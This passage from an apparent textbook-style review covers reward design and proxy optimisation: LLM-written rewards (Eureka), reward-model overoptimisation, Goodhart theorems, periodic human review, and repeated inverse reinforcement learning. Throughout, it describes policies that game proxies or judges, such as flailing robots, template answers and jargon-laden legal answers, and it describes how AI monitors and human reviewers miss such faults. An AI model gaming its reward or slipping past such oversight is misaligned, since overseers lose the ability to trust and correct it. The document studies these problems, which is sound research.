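Automated search removes the limit of four attempts in an hour. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of each task and the source code of its simulated environment, and asked it to write reward functions. They used the same loop as in the button-press example, but in the main experiments each search had five rounds of 16 reward functions, and they ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 reward functions.

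GPT-4 receives a record of how each component of the best reward changed during training, because the overall score would not show which component needs work. For a task in which a robot hand turns an object, the paper illustrates three kinds of edit: making the reward for the right orientation steeper, rewriting the formula for keeping the fingertips close, and adding a penalty for spinning too fast.

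Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. This is more impressive because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards. But Eureka also selected its rewards by training with those settings, so the result does not show how well its rewards would work with other settings. Ma and colleagues acknowledge, citing Booth and colleagues, that a reward's success depends on the algorithm. They respond by giving GPT-4 detailed feedback on how the algorithm they are using is learning, which may well produce a reward that suits that algorithm better but is also more specialised to it.

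Researchers have since proposed many refinements to this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether they help by comparing six published methods on simulated robot tasks. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained only four. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards and recombines them, was the strongest on three of the four groups of tasks. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

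The researchers also switched 30 individual design choices on and off, and only four clearly helped:

- testing each policy at the point in training where it collected the most of its own reward;
- summarising the feedback before the language model sees it;
- scoring candidates by whether the task succeeded;
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the search.

Many of the choices that did not help had seemed good to the people who proposed them, including the benchmark's own team. This is a reason to distrust intuition about how to search for rewards, as well as about the rewards themselves, where Booth and colleagues' study already gave reason for distrust.

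More rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. In one test, Eureka's language model wrote 16 rewards for each of ten tasks. On seven tasks, writing them all at once or over several rounds made little difference. On the other three, writing them all at once did worst, so feedback helps where the first attempts fall short.

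Searching for a reward by trial and error can improve the trained policies without bringing the reward closer to the *reference reward*, the hand-written reward that comes with each benchmark task and that the language model never sees. The researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward, ignoring differences that come only from harmless shaping. Of 40 combinations of method and manipulation task, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in one and rose in ten, but the trained policies still improved. This isn't necessarily a failure, since the reference reward is only one person's attempt to express the intended goal, and being close to it did not predict success. But the results suggest that the loop finds a reward that trains a good policy, and that designers should not read that reward as a statement of what they wanted.

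One form of reward shaping is known to leave the best policy unchanged. The rewards that the language model wrote in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) did not generally take that form, so they may have changed which policy was best. The paper compares revising a reward to debugging software, and uses training records to flag some common faults.

### What is left for people to check

An automated search would probably have caught P25's mistake. A search like Eureka's trains an agent on every candidate reward and scores the result on the true measure, so a reward that left the agent drinking would score close to zero if the search tested a layout with a long walk. But this protection depends on the score being accurate, and a search that tries hundreds of rewards has many more chances than a person to find one that scores well only because of a flaw in the scoring.

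The 2026 benchmark found such flaws in its own reference rewards. Two of its tasks ask a simulated humanoid to walk and to crawl, and their reference rewards give points for things like posture and forward speed. Of 67 trained policies, nine reached at least 75 per cent of the reference reward. Most of these policies flailed, and human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both scored about as high. In another task, a robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

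Only two people rated the videos, both of them authors of the paper, who knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. Their ratings of naturalness agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.54), although almost anyone would presumably agree about the flailing. The nine policies also don't show that high scores cause strange movement, because the raters gave the lowest mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings on these two tasks, whatever the policy's score. Across all the tasks, 75 clips showed a policy that had largely achieved its goal, and the raters found 11 of those unnatural. The two hand-written policies are the strongest evidence, because they show that a policy can score highly on these tasks without walking or crawling properly.

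Some researchers want to automate the score too. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that automated reward design still relies on success measures that people write, and uses a language model to derive them from a description of the task instead. This saves labour, but the same kind of system then defines success and writes the rewards. If the measures and the rewards are based on the same misreading of the description, the score will not reveal the error.

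Other methods show images of the trained policy to a model that can interpret them and ask how well the policy did the task. In the 2026 study, such a judge was about as accurate as people on poor policies. On policies with high benchmark scores, its average error almost doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23. The judge is therefore least reliable when a search has to choose between good policies. It had also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. The researchers discovered this by watching the clips themselves and had to render them again.

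## Why does optimising a provisional objective first help and then harm?

A proxy can be wrong without doing harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy overrates every output by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so choosing the output with the highest proxy score is as good as choosing by the true objective. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors are correlated with the features that optimisation selects for.

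That link can arise in three ways. Optimisation favours outputs that the proxy happens to overrate, takes resources away from whatever the proxy leaves out, and moves the policy towards outputs on which nobody has tested the proxy. The first usually makes results less good than the proxy predicted, but the other two can make them worse than they were before.

### Selecting on noise

Suppose that the true value of each candidate comes from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and that the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise from the same distribution. A designer draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. On average, the winner scores about 3.5 on the proxy and 1.8 in truth:

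1. The proxy adds two independent standard normal variables, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 100 draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, which gives a proxy score of 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5.
3. True value and noise vary equally, so each contributes half of that score on average.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. But the designer still gains from choosing this way. With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, the winner would score about 5.4 on the proxy and have a true value of about 2.7, so both the shortfall and the true value would be larger.

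Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normally distributed noise. If both averages are zero, then

expected true value = proxy score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true value. But the true score fell in their experiments, so they concluded that something other than this kind of noise must be responsible. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that noise with a much heavier tail than the true value can be harmful, because the highest scores then come mostly from extreme errors.

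### Taking from what the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can specify only some of them to a machine. True utility rises with every attribute. A resource constraint limits which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy rises with the specified attributes and does not depend on the rest. The machine changes the world gradually until the proxy reaches its maximum.

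One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and true utility is U = A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers settle for A + B as the proxy.

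Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the system begins with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement. If the machine raises A and B together and lowers C and D together, it passes through these states:

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

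Optimisation goes from helping to harming because the exchange rate between the attributes worsens. In the first step, the machine gives up two units each of diversity and well-being and gets four units each of revenue and engagement. In the last step, it gives up one unit each of diversity and well-being for 0.07 units each of revenue and engagement. That step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true utility by almost 1.9, but the machine still takes it because the proxy leaves out diversity and well-being.

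By Theorem 1, if the machine settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final. This is not always disastrous. The recommender's users end up only 1.9 points worse off than they started, because the floor is 0.

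Theorem 2 says when the loss can be as large as one likes. It has two conditions:

- For any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a bounded (strictly, a compact) set. Loosely, if the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough floor.

Under these conditions, optimising a fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually brings utility below any given level, regardless of which attributes the proxy includes or which algorithm the machine uses.

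A smaller example shows how the floor determines the final utility. Let utility be U = A + B, let the constraint be e^A + e^B ≤ 2, and let the proxy be A alone. Starting from A = B = 0, the machine can keep raising A slightly by lowering B, though A can never exceed 0.69. It therefore lowers B to its floor. Utility ends at about −9.3 if that floor is −10, and at about −999 if it is −1,000.

The bounded-set condition also matters. If the constraint were A + B ≤ 10, the machine could convert all of B into A and utility would stay at 10. The loss comes from diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute is worth less or takes more to produce than the one before. Diminishing returns are common, so this condition is fairly mild.

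The model's other, stronger assumptions are that all attributes compete for one resource, the machine optimises as far as it can, and the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that revising the proxy can prevent the loss. In practice, some neglected attributes rise along with the measured ones. For example, users of a healthy community may well click on more ads. The recommender cannot produce unlimited losses, because the limit on the sum of squares keeps every attribute between −10 and 10.

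*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a related geometric explanation. It represents each policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state, so the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. The proxy and the true reward each correspond to a direction in this space. If these directions are less than a right angle apart, moving in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward. But once the policy reaches a side of the shape, further optimisation has to move it along that side, and the direction that most increases the proxy may reduce the true reward. As in the recommender, the proxy stays the same throughout, and the harm begins when the policy reaches a limit.

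### Moving beyond the training data

A proxy can also fail because the policy starts to behave in ways the designer did not have in mind. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) simulate traffic in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is to reduce everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy looks sensible. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below that of ordinary driving. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in RLHF.

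Learned reward models have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, where the rule fails. The researchers had seen models do this in other experiments.

The gold reward model in their main experiments had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues expressed distance from the base policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two formulas fitted the gold score well:

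best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain over the base policy. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downwards. The curve for best-of-n sampling is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and is back at the base policy's level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the decline is more gradual, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. (The second formula probably fails very close to the base policy, where its slope would be infinite.)

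The team chose the formula for best-of-n sampling using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. β fell smoothly as the reward models grew, so larger ones could be optimised further before harm set in. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to selection on noise, and most of the decline to outputs outside the training data. They did not test these causes separately, so this is an interpretation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, provide some support for it. They reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models, and also with a quarter of the preference labels deliberately reversed. Then they trained five reward models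 on the same data, varying only the random starting points and the order of the data, and scored each response by the lowest of the five scores. With best-of-n sampling, the decline disappeared. Taking the lowest score would not have removed a decline caused by a mistake that all five models shared, so the decline probably came from errors that differ between models. Such errors are expected where the training data give little guidance.

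### How much can the comparisons support?

Researchers have since found the same pattern with other kinds of proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested direct preference optimisation and similar methods. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted those results, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found this rise and fall with written rubrics, where a language model checks each answer against a list of criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same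 answers climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

The problem occurred even though the rubrics were explicit and anyone could read them. Many criteria were generic, such as "well-organized", and the policy drifted towards template-like answers that the training judge accepted. Yang and colleagues point out that if the training judge were merely too generous by a fixed amount, this could not make the stronger judge's score fall. However, the stronger judge may also have faults, and these could grow as the answers become stranger.

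Aouad and colleagues addressed a question that Gao's formulas left open, namely how far a given number of comparisons allows a policy to move. They derive an approximate upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

K is the KL divergence from the base policy, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

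The reasoning is similar to the example of picking the best of 100 candidates. The highest of n normal draws lies at most about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so the data can do no more than help pick the best relevant response among them. Moving further than about log(pM) from the base policy therefore brings no benefit. Collecting more data also helps very little. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), a team with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion to double its gain.

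In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, against 99.0 per cent for log M and 57.1 per cent for M itself. Returns therefore clearly diminish, but the data give little reason to prefer the square root to the plain logarithm. The experiments involved selecting among the base policy's own responses, not training new policies, so it is unclear how well the rule carries over to reinforcement learning.

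Their theory predicts a plateau rather than a fall, because the theoretical proxy gives every response its expected true reward given the data. A response that no comparison covers gets the average score, so optimisation does not push the policy towards it. A real reward model may give such a response a very high score that the data do not justify. This suggests that the decline requires overconfidence about unfamiliar outputs, since ignorance alone would only limit the gain.

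### Accurate judges, larger policies and other shapes

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that developers often cannot spot a dangerous proxy by testing its accuracy in advance. They trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used those judges to train story-writing policies. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher gold rating. One reasoning judge that was 79.2 per cent accurate also produced a better policy than a later version of itself that was 82.3 per cent accurate.

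The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the comparison does not show that reasoning was at fault. The gold model was a verdict-only judge, which may have biased the results towards that kind, and a follow-up with another judge was inconclusive (42 wins out of 80 for the verdict-only side). Still, the mismatch between accuracy and usefulness would make sense if the judges erred on stories unlike the human-written ones in the fixed test set. During training, they had to guide policies whose stories kept changing.

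Policy size may matter more than Gao and colleagues thought. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a summary of the evidence, still cites this finding, with the warning that it rests on only two sizes. In Raychev's experiments with a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while two smaller ones were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. With a verdict-only judge, larger policies did better.

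These results do not contradict Gao's outright, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, and a large policy may cover the same distance in fewer steps. Whatever the explanation, an earlier peak is a practical problem for a developer who plans a run in steps.

The same study also shows that a high gold score may guarantee little. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage opened with the same line. The gold model compared only two stories at a time, so it could not penalise sameness across the whole collection. It left out variety, just as the recommender's proxy left out diversity. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with a gold model cannot show the further gap between the labels and what people want.

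A rise followed by a fall is not the only possible pattern. Khalaf and colleagues list four for the true reward under methods such as best-of-n sampling: steady improvement, improvement then decline, decline then improvement, and immediate decline. They state a theorem that any bounded true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, but it seems to need an extra condition. Suppose responses are ranked from lowest to highest proxy score, and the lowest 20 per cent have a true reward of 0, the next 40 per cent 6, the next 35 per cent 4 and the top 5 per cent 5. The expected true reward is then 4.05 for a single draw, 4.58 for the best of two, 4.36 for the best of seven and 4.99 for the best of 100, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

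The decline can start very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a model as it was trained in legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end, the model used more citations and legal jargon than before training, and its accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points.

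### Is any proxy safe to optimise without limit?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy could be completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

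The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

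The main result is that this safety disappears once policies can choose actions at random. Among all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. For example, one policy might have the robot clean only the attic, one day in ten, while another has it always clean the kitchen. The two-room proxy gives the first policy 0.1 points and the second 0, but their true values are 0.1 and 1. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that involve almost no chance. Useful unhackable proxies are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is limited enough, for example to a finite list.

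The definition of an unhackable proxy is very demanding, so this result does not prove that every imperfect proxy is dangerous. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues themselves say the definition is arguably too strict. It also counts a proxy as hackable if it undervalues a very good outcome that the agent would never reach, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition too restrictive for practical use, and instead define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under the base policy.

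The theorem rules out an unconditional guarantee that an imperfect proxy is safe, so anyone who wants to be sure of its safety has to limit either the policies available or the amount of optimisation. How often reward hacking occurs in practice is an empirical question. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

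### Why early success misleads a trial loop

A designer who followed the recommender from its starting point to (5, 5, 5, 5) would have seen the proxy rise from 2 to 10 and true utility rise from 16 to 20. Raising the proxy by the remaining 4.1 points would lower utility by 5.9 points, but the designer could reasonably conclude from the earlier gains that the proxy worked and optimise it harder.

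The early part of the curve gives little information about the rest, because the proxy score and the true score can both rise at first in each of three cases. If the proxy's only fault is ordinary noise, optimising harder will keep helping, though by less than the proxy score suggests. If the proxy omits something that competes with what it measures, the gains will eventually reverse. With a reward model, the outcome depends on how it scores outputs that the policy has not yet produced.

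Trial and error also tends to leave the faults that are hardest to see, such as the low crash penalties for self-driving cars. Waiting for the first signs of trouble may not be enough, because Skalse and colleagues note that in some experiments the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising. Even a slow decline is easy to miss without an independent measure. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, the training judge alone would have shown 360 more steps of apparent progress after the model had passed its best.

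## When does regular revision of the objective prevent the damage?

The recommender in the four-attribute example did harm because it kept optimising A + B after the exchange was no longer worthwhile. A designer who checked at the right moment could have changed the proxy or switched the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model to allow this and work out when such interventions leave the human better off.

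### Reviews at fixed intervals

In the extended model, the human and the machine take turns:

1. At the end of each interval, the human sees the current state of the world and how it got there.
2. The human keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off.
3. The machine pursues whatever proxy it now has until the next review.

The human can still name only a limited number of attributes in any one proxy.

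With reviews alone, the best result the human can guarantee against a worst-case machine is a gain of zero, which comes from switching it off immediately (Proposition 3). A machine told to raise ad revenue, the proxy, might raise it slightly while wrecking the community's well-being. This damage can happen however short the interval between reviews.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces attributes outside the proxy only to increase those inside it. The recommender may still sacrifice well-being, but only to increase revenue. This is a generous assumption, since a proxy that omits well-being gives the machine no incentive to avoid wasting it.

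The human also has to name the right attributes. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is the utility gained from one more unit of it, divided by the amount of the scarce resource that unit uses. In the example, every attribute adds 1 to utility per unit and uses the resource at a rate of 2s, where s is the attribute's current level. Its sensitivity is 1/(2s), so the attributes with the lowest levels matter most.

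By Theorem 3, if the human names the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the machine is efficient, any small enough change that raises the proxy also raises true utility, because the machine moves the resource from attributes where it adds little utility to attributes where it adds more. Proposition 4 extends this result to a series of small changes. The furthest the machine can move between reviews is its top speed multiplied by the time between them, and utility is sure to rise as long as that distance stays within the region Theorem 3 covers.

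Suppose that the recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) with A + B as its proxy, and that A and B each rise by one unit a week:

| Week | A and B | C and D | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.4 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.7 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 16 |

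A + B is the right proxy at the start. In week 4 the four sensitivities are equal, so no choice of attributes comes with a guarantee any more and the rule is to stop. This happens to be the best possible state. Someone who first checks in week 5 has lost little, but by week 6 the whole gain is gone. Half a day later, C and D reach zero and utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

A review interval that is safe early on may be too long later. From week 0, utility stays above its starting level for six weeks. From week 3, when utility is 19.7, it stays above that level for only about 1.8 weeks. The designer therefore has to review the objective more often as the system gets better, though most people would probably review a system less often when it has been performing well.

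The rule can also stop too soon. In the state (4, 4, 4, 7.2), three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity. If the human can name only two, Theorem 3 no longer applies, and utility stays at 19.2. Proposition 5 solves this by adding a further requirement, that the machine holds every unmentioned attribute constant. The human then names the most and the least sensitive attributes at each review. Here is how that goes if the machine finishes each trade before the next review:

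- Trading A against D gives (5.8, 4, 4, 5.8), with a utility of 19.7.
- Trading A against B gives (5, 5, 4, 5.8), with a utility of 19.8.
- Trading C against D gives (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best possible state, given smooth utility and constraint functions with the usual diminishing returns. They also acknowledge that it would be hard to build a machine that does not change a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

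All these results depend on the human being able to recognise more than they can specify. The designers left well-being out of the proxy because it was hard to measure, yet at each review they have to know how much of it remains and how much it matters. Expecting this is reasonable if well-being is like a backflip, which people can recognise without being able to define, but less reasonable if the designers left it out because nobody can tell how the community is doing.

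### Counting surprises

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) requires less of the human, who only has to notice bad behaviour and show what to do instead. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. In the repeated version, an agent faces a series of tasks, each with its own known reward, such as points for parallel parking. The human also has a hidden reward that stays the same in every task and covers things like courtesy to other drivers. An agent that knows only the task reward might park neatly but block in the car behind.

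For each task, the agent proposes a policy. If that policy falls short of the best one by less than a tolerance ε, the human lets it pass. Otherwise the human is surprised and demonstrates the best policy. The agent learns from these surprises as follows:

1. It keeps a region of hidden rewards that are still possible, and acts as if the one at the centre were correct.
2. A demonstration shows that the human's policy beats the agent's. The reward at the centre implied that it did not, so that reward must be wrong.
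3. The agent cuts the region through its centre and discards the side that fits the demonstration worse.
4. It draws the smallest possible ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around what remains and starts again from the new centre.

Each surprise shrinks the region by at least a fixed proportion, but a small area around the true reward always survives, so the surprises must eventually run out. With hidden rewards between −1 and 1 in each dimension, the proof gives

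number of surprises ≤ 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of dimensions of the hidden reward. With ten dimensions and a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is about 1,570 surprises. Making the tolerance ten times stricter raises it only to about 2,080, but with 100 dimensions it is about 167,500. These are worst-case figures. Amin and colleagues also prove that some sequences of tasks force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × log(1/ε), so some dependence on d is unavoidable.

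In the basic version, d is one less than the number of states the world can be in, so the limit would be too large to be useful for a household robot. If the hidden reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features, and the limit may be manageable. But someone then has to list the features, and if the list leaves out blocked-in cars, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

The limit assumes that the agent does not choose its tasks and that they may be the hardest possible ones to learn from. If the agent can design its own tasks, the number of demonstrations needed is proportional to log(1/ε) and does not depend on d. The agent builds a world where in every state the human can either stay or leave for a reference state worth zero. If the human stays, the hidden reward plus the task reward there is at least zero. The agent then adjusts the task rewards and requests another demonstration,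 which halves the uncertainty each time. Seven demonstrations are enough to determine every state's reward to within 0.01, because each one shows what the human would do from every state and so lets the agent refine all its estimates at once.

People more often demonstrate a single run than a complete policy. To allow for this, Amin and colleagues have the human take over from the point where the agent went wrong, because a fresh run might never reach the same difficulty. The agent must collect a batch of these corrections before each cut. The limit on surprises then grows roughly with 1/ε², so ten times the precision can mean a hundred times as many surprises.

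### Why one kind of task is not enough

Watching someone do a single task cannot reveal their reward function, because infinitely many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. A porter who crosses an empty room in a straight line may care a lot about vases or not at all. Even a reward function that is zero everywhere fits, since it makes every route equally good.

An observer can tell these possibilities apart by watching varied tasks. If there is a vase in the room, for example, the careful porter walks round it. Amin and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by the same constant in every state, a difference with no practical effect. With enough variety, an observer could in principle work out everything that matters. But if every available action affects some feature equally, the observer can't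 learn from demonstrations how much the human cares about it.

This makes a long period without surprises hard to interpret. If the tasks hardly vary, the agent can keep copying its first demonstration and never make another mistake, although it has learned little about the hidden reward. The limit on the number of surprises also doesn't determine when they will happen. An agent that has drawn no complaints in a year of working in empty rooms may still have all of its surprises involving vases ahead of it.

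Human demonstrators make mistakes too, and later research deals with some of them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance by no more than a stated amount. The set never grows as demonstrations come in, and it is certain to shrink when a new demonstrator covers enough unfamiliar ground with a small enough stated error. Some useless rewards always remain, including one that is the same everywhere, so the researchers need extra rules to choose among those left. The method also relies on the stated errors, so a demonstrator who claims to be better than they are could cause it to eliminate the true reward.

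Closely related work measures the total value lost instead of counting surprises. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025), a learner tries to predict a person's choices and sees the actual choice after every round. Over T rounds, the total loss grows at most in proportion to n × ln T, where n is the number of dimensions, so the bound rises ever more slowly. If some of the person's choices are poor, the bound gains a term that depends on the square root of the total value the person loses by making them.

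Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, found a limit of about d × log d, which does not grow with time, for problems such as choosing a fixed number of items from a list. Their learner can also detect bad data by finding choices that contradict each other. If one choice implies that apples are worth more than pears, another that pears are worth more than plums, and a third that plums are worth more than apples, at least one must be a mistake, and the learner starts again. With C mistaken choices, the limit becomes C + 1 times as large. They left open whether a similarly small limit exists for problems in general. In both papers the human makes the choice in every round, which takes much more of the human's time than giving a demonstration after each surprise.

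### Does anyone see the harm in time?

Amin and colleagues suggest that a policy whose faults the human never notices should not count as a mistake. This is convenient for the proof, but over-optimisation is dangerous partly because people may fail to notice it. If nobody notices a fall in well-being, the agent has caused no surprises and nothing prompts it to change.

Frequent reviews don't help if the reviewer sees only the proxy. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for a program that repeatedly replaces itself with a version that scores higher on a timed test. Suppose the first version can solve all ten tasks, but none within the time limit. Each new version solves one more task within the limit and two fewer outside it. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5 and the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. A reviewer who checked only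 the test score after each update would have approved all five, because the score rose every time.

People who look at the work itself can also miss defects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would have exposed those faults. More frequent reviews of this kind would presumably fail in the same way.

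The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. That is encouraging for Proposition 4, which requires short intervals, although the number of steps does not measure how much damage an agent can do in each one. The trend is less encouraging at the companies building the most advanced models, where, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), people review only a small part of what agents do, usually after other AI systems have filtered it. The paper cites Anthropic as reporting that its staff manually review about 50 records of agent activity a week, chosen from those that an automated monitor has flagged. In the model's terms, the human now sees only a sample chosen by another machine instead of the state of the world.

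Tired reviewers may also make the training signal worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how an overseer who has lost track of an agent's work may approve any plan that reads fluently. If developers treat these approvals as successes, training favours plans that are easy to skim. This mechanism is proposed rather than measured, but it would mean that reviews get worse as their number goes up.

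### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a late review can still reverse the damage. A human who finds the recommender at (7, 7, 1, 1) can make C + D the new proxy, and an efficient machine will move back towards (5, 5, 5, 5). Content diversity might recover this way, but a community whose members have left may not return when the ranking changes.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that guarantees for learning by trial and error nearly always assume that no single mistake does too much harm. Such guarantees are usually that the average loss per round will approach zero, but a low average can still include a loss that is irreversible. An agent that avoids catastrophe with a probability of 99.9 per cent in each round has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues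 therefore multiply the probabilities together and require the agent's total risk, rather than its average risk, to come close to that of a human mentor.

Their agent can ask the mentor what to do before it acts. Even so, in the worst case an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could certainly have avoided it. An agent can bring both its extra risk and its rate of asking towards zero if the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough to learn, in a precise technical sense, and if advice about one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same model, and notes that adding up the losses instead of multiplying the probabilities would measure the total amount of irreversible damage.

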